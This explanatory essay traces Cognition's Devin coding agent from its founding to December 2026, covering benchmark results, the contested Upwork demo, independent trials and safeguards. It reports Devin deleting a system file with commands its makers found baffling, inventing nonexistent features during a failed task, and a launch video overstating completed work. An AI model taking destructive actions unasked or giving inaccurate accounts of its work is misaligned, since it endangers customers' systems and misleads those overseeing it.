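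The bet on agents was about products. As Wu explained in *The Making of Devin by Cognition AI*, a conference talk from mid-2024, chatbots and GitHub Copilot both complete text that the user begins. An agent also has to decide what to do next, so it needs to be much more consistent. In Forbes' *Codebreakers* (2024), he called this an opportunity "to move from text completion to task completion".

Evidence from the time is stronger for Cognition's bet on agents than for its bet on reinforcement learning. Devin was plainly an agent, and Wu was explaining that choice within months of the launch. He described the bet on reinforcement learning in interviews from 2025, when the method had already succeeded, and neither the launch post nor the technical report that followed it mentions the method. Cognition may have been keeping quiet about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and its risks, approved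 of the company's silence about how Devin worked, calling it "not only the safe but also the smart thing" in *Breakthrough in AI agents*.

### Why they chose code

As self-described nerds, the founders were drawn to coding. Coding also suited both bets, because a computer can run code and show what happened. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) includes a bug fix that illustrates this.

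The bug was in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The library can fit a statistical model from several starting points and should then report the best score, but it sometimes reported a different one. Someone had described the problem on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and suggested a line to add.

Devin normally starts with a plan and revises it as it learns more. In this case it added the suggested line exactly as described, although the line used a variable that the program hadn't defined yet. Devin then put the test from the bug report into the project's test file and ran it. The test produced errors, so Devin corrected its edit and ran the test again. This time the test passed, and Devin stopped.

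A text-completion tool would have stopped after the bad edit and left a programmer to find the mistake, but Devin could use the error to decide what to do next in the same task. A company training a model can also use the result as a score for reinforcement learning, counting the attempt as a success if the tests pass. This training changes the model so that it does better on later tasks.

### From contest solver to Devin

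At the Thanksgiving hackathon, the group first built a solver for competitive programming problems. It worked in a loop and used test results to improve its answers, according to Turing Post. Contest problems were the easiest place to try this because they come with full specifications and automatic judging. The founders then built separate agents, with names like DevSteven and DevWalden, that delivered only finished code. They later merged the agents into one and called it Devin.

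The team became convinced shortly before Christmas 2023, when Devin set up a complicated data server that they could not. They had spent hours reading installation documents and trying different commands before they gave up and handed the job to Devin. Yan told Forbes that it ran "the most witchcraft, black-magic-looking commands". For a while it seemed to be doing no better than they had, but then a status light that had been red for hours turned green. Devin had deleted a faulty system file that the team had overlooked. Forbes calls this the first major task Devin completed.

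Unlike a contest problem, the server came with no statement of what was wrong, so Devin had to work it out by trying things. If the story is accurate, the prototype could sometimes find a fault this way. But the founders told the story to a magazine a year later, and there is no published log of the commands. They also remembered it because it worked, and an agent that succeeds at only one hard task in twenty will still produce some successes if its makers try it on enough of them.

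The story is better evidence of why the founders committed to the project. Yan said it was the moment he realised how much software engineering would change. The story also shows a risk, because Devin deleted a system file using commands that baffled its makers. This did no harm because the server was already broken, but it could have been a disaster on a server with customers' data. Wu later said on Cheeky Pint that Cognition advises customers not to give Devin access to their live databases.

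The "eight pivots" that Wu discussed with Lenny's Newsletter were probably smaller changes than the phrase suggests. According to an unofficial summary of the episode, *Scott Wu on Devin and the Future of Software Engineering*, Cognition was building coding agents throughout, and the pivots changed how the agent fitted into a team, which tasks it took on and when it handed work back to a person. If so, the supposed change from cryptocurrency wasn't one of the eight.

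### The benchmark result

Cognition launched Devin as "the first AI software engineer". Cognition (2024) added on X that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews from leading AI companies, which it did not name, and had "completed real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelance work. Outsiders could best check another claim, Devin's score on SWE-bench.

SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, from popular open-source Python projects. An AI system gets the text of an issue and the project's code as it stood at the time, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their fix. The system doesn't see these tests, and its changes must pass all of them.

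Cognition ran Devin on 570 issues, a random quarter of the set, with no human help and a limit of 45 minutes per issue. Devin resolved 79 of them, or 13.86%. A different random sample might easily have moved that figure by two or three points. The best earlier result came from Anthropic's model Claude 2, which resolved 4.80% of issues when told which files to edit and 1.96% when a separate search program chose the files.

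Cognition acknowledged that the conditions were not "strictly comparable". Devin had to find the right files itself, which made its task harder than Claude 2's in the 4.80% result. But Claude 2 had to write its change in one go, whereas Devin could run code, look at errors and try again. Some 72% of Devin's successful runs took more than ten minutes. The result is good support for the bet on agents, but weaker evidence that Devin was better at reasoning, because the report has no test of Claude 2 with Devin's tools, or of Devin's underlying model without them.

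Cognition removed later versions of each project so that Devin couldn't look up the real fix, checked the successful runs by hand for copying from the internet, and published Devin's edits. Devin's underlying models had probably been trained on these projects, but so had competing models. Some issues were nearly impossible to solve. For example, one Django test required an error message whose exact wording appeared only in the hidden test.

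Devin failed some issues because it didn't make every change they required. One issue involved four comparison operators in an algebra library, but Devin changed only one, and in the wrong part of the code. In another, it had to add an option to every dataset in scikit-learn and missed two. Devin resolved 23 of 100 sampled issues when Cognition also gave it the hidden tests, so a precise statement of success seems to have helped a lot.

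Devin resolved about one issue in seven, and some developers questioned whether it should be called an AI software engineer. LeadDev quoted Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, as saying Devin felt like no more than a "heavily work-in-progress prototype".

### The Upwork video

One launch video showed Devin doing a job from Upwork. The client had asked for detailed instructions on how to use EC2, Amazon's rented servers, to run some computer-vision models from a public repository. In April 2024 a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs compared the job posting with the video. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* summarises the criticisms.

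Cognition had given Devin only the sentence about running the models and told it to figure out the rest. Devin got a model running and wrote a report on sample results, but it never wrote the instructions the client had asked for. It also fixed a bug in a file it had created, which is less impressive than finding one in the client's code. The work took many hours, while the host of Internet of Bugs answered the client's actual question in about 30 minutes. The video showed a search for "road damage", which suggests that someone had looked for a suitable job.

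Yan had run the demonstration himself, and he replied on 15 April. According to Turing Post, he acknowledged that he had not copied the client's request word for word, and pointed out that Devin was already running on an EC2 machine. This explains why he might have had Devin run the model directly, but it doesn't justify the word "completed", since the client would still have been waiting for the instructions. The video did show Devin getting unfamiliar software to work, which was an achievement for an agent in early 2024, and Cognition could have limited its claim to that.

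### The first independent trials

Cognition made Devin generally available on 10 December 2024. A month later the AI research company Answer.AI published a trial. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, reported 3 successes in 20 tasks, with 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. Their list of tasks breaks down like this:

| Kind of task | Succeeded | Failed | Inconclusive |
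|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In its best result, Devin moved data from a Notion database into Google Sheets. This took about an hour but only a few minutes of a person's time. In one of its worst, the team asked it to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway. Railway doesn't allow this, but Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features that didn't exist. On another task, a team member worked through Devin's attempts for several hours, then gave up and wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes.

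None of the nine tasks on existing code succeeded, which fits David Sacks's guess that Devin would struggle with existing code, but the sample is too small to settle it. If the three successes had been spread at random across the 20 tasks, there would have been about a one-in-seven chance that none fell among those nine. Several of the failures also involved nbdev, an unusual tool that Answer.AI relies on, so Devin might have done better at a more conventional company.

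The team's more serious complaint was that they couldn't predict which tasks the agent would succeed at. An agent that fails most of the time can still be useful if its user knows which tasks to give it. Otherwise, the user has to check everything, which can take longer than doing the work.

*Testing Devin* (2024), by an engineer at Liquid AI, describes a similar experience. Devin fully succeeded at only the simplest of ten tasks after using $212 of credits. Four months later, the same engineer was paying $500 a month for Devin to work on personal projects. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), he compared it to having three to five interns per engineer, with five about the limit because the engineer still had to finish the interns' work.

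Much of the later improvement came from other companies' models. Cognition's *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents*, from September 2024, describes a test of a new OpenAI model that often backtracked and considered other options before answering. With it, Devin was more likely to find the root cause of an error rather than just fix its symptoms. On a customer page, Anthropic credits its Claude Sonnet 3.6 with a 3.5-fold increase in merged pull requests (proposed code changes accepted into a codebase) per week at Cognition.

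Cognition also trains models. Wu told Every in 2025 that the company used reinforcement learning and other methods to adapt models to engineering work, but left building the base models to larger companies. The founders were right about reinforcement learning, and they got much of the benefit through the companies that supplied their base models.

### Safeguards, review and jobs at the launch

Wu wrote little about safety in the launch post. He said that Devin worked in a "sandboxed compute environment", a computer kept apart from other systems, and that it completed tasks "for you to review", reported its progress and accepted feedback. His only comment on jobs was that engineers could focus on "more interesting problems" and their teams on "more ambitious goals".

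The technical report describes precautions against cheating on the benchmark and suggests that people could guide agents by writing tests for them to pass. Neither document covers misuse, harmful mistakes or the possibility that programmers will lose work.

Cognition had at least one safeguard that it did not mention. In *The Age of Async Agents*, a 2026 Latent Space interview, Yan said the company had separated Devin's "brain" from its machine from the start. The program that directs the agent runs outside the computer where Devin works, and nothing on that computer can reach it. Customers can then limit the machine to the passwords and keys that a task needs.

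When asked about jobs, Wu told Forbes that a shortage of programmers had been holding the field back, so massive job losses were not imminent. In his 2024 talk he predicted that there would be far more software engineers than ever, because programming had grown each time it became easier, from punch cards to assembly language to C. The precedent is reasonable, but programmers still had to write every program with those tools. Cognition also has good reason to prefer this forecast, since it sells an autonomous engineer.

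### How far Cognition had got by December 2026

On 3 December 2026 Cognition (2026) announced that it had raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* that this was the company's third round of the year and that its valuation had tripled since May. Annualised revenue, which projects current revenue over a full year, had risen from nearly $900 million in September to more than $1.4 billion. This figure covers the whole company, including Windsurf.

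Customers are willing to pay for Devin. Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, said in October that 14,000 of the bank's engineers used it. Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*, quotes her as saying that the bank had brought work in-house and cut its spending on technology vendors by 30% as a result. That figure excludes the pay of the bank's own staff, who now do some of the work, so it doesn't measure the change in the total cost of writing software.

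Revenue doesn't measure autonomy, since a company may pay a lot for an agent that needs constant supervision but still saves time. In *Devin 2.0 and the Future of SWE*, Wu (2025) suggested a better measure: how much work an agent can do before a person has to step in.

By that measure, Devin has improved a lot. In May 2025 it produced about 25% of Cognition's own pull requests, and the company expected 50% by the end of the year. Cognition may have missed that target, because Devin made only 16% of the commits (saved changes to the code) in the company's repositories in January 2026, although commits and pull requests aren't quite the same thing. By March the share was 80%. Yan told Latent Space that the number of merged pull requests had grown sevenfold in two or three months, while the engineering staff had grown by about 10%. Cole Murray, who builds a similar open-source system and took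 part in the interview, dated the change to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI around December 2025. With those models, an agent could usually go from a good specification to a finished pull request with little help.

Cognition launched Devin Bots in November 2026. Each Bot is meant to maintain a whole area of a company's software for days or weeks, assigning tasks to other Devin agents. For example, it might build an Android version of an iPhone app and update it as the original changes. This is much closer to an engineer's job than fixing one issue in 45 minutes. Cognition says that Bots are its fastest-growing product yet and that the number of Devin's pull requests merged each day has risen 95% since September.

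People still decide what to build. A Bot contacts them when it gets stuck or needs a decision, and administrators choose which code and tools it can use. Review still matters. The Latent Space discussion covered why projects that merge agents' code without review tend to break down after about two weeks. A count of merged pull requests doesn't include how many attempts failed or how much correction the successful ones needed. Answer.AI recorded both for 20 tasks, but it tested a version of Devin that is now almost two years old.

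Cognition has done less to pursue the wider aim in its launch post. It still depends on other companies for much of its models' reasoning ability. 智东西's *再融200亿！全球最贵AI编程独角兽诞生，三华人创业，超越Cursor* (2026) reports that Cognition has based several recent versions of its own models on Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Wu told Every in 2025 that pure logical reasoning was no longer the bottleneck, and that models now needed to learn the practical details of particular jobs. Cognition plans to spend its new funding on agents that work as a team of coworkers and on software security, so nearly three years after the launch it is still working on code.
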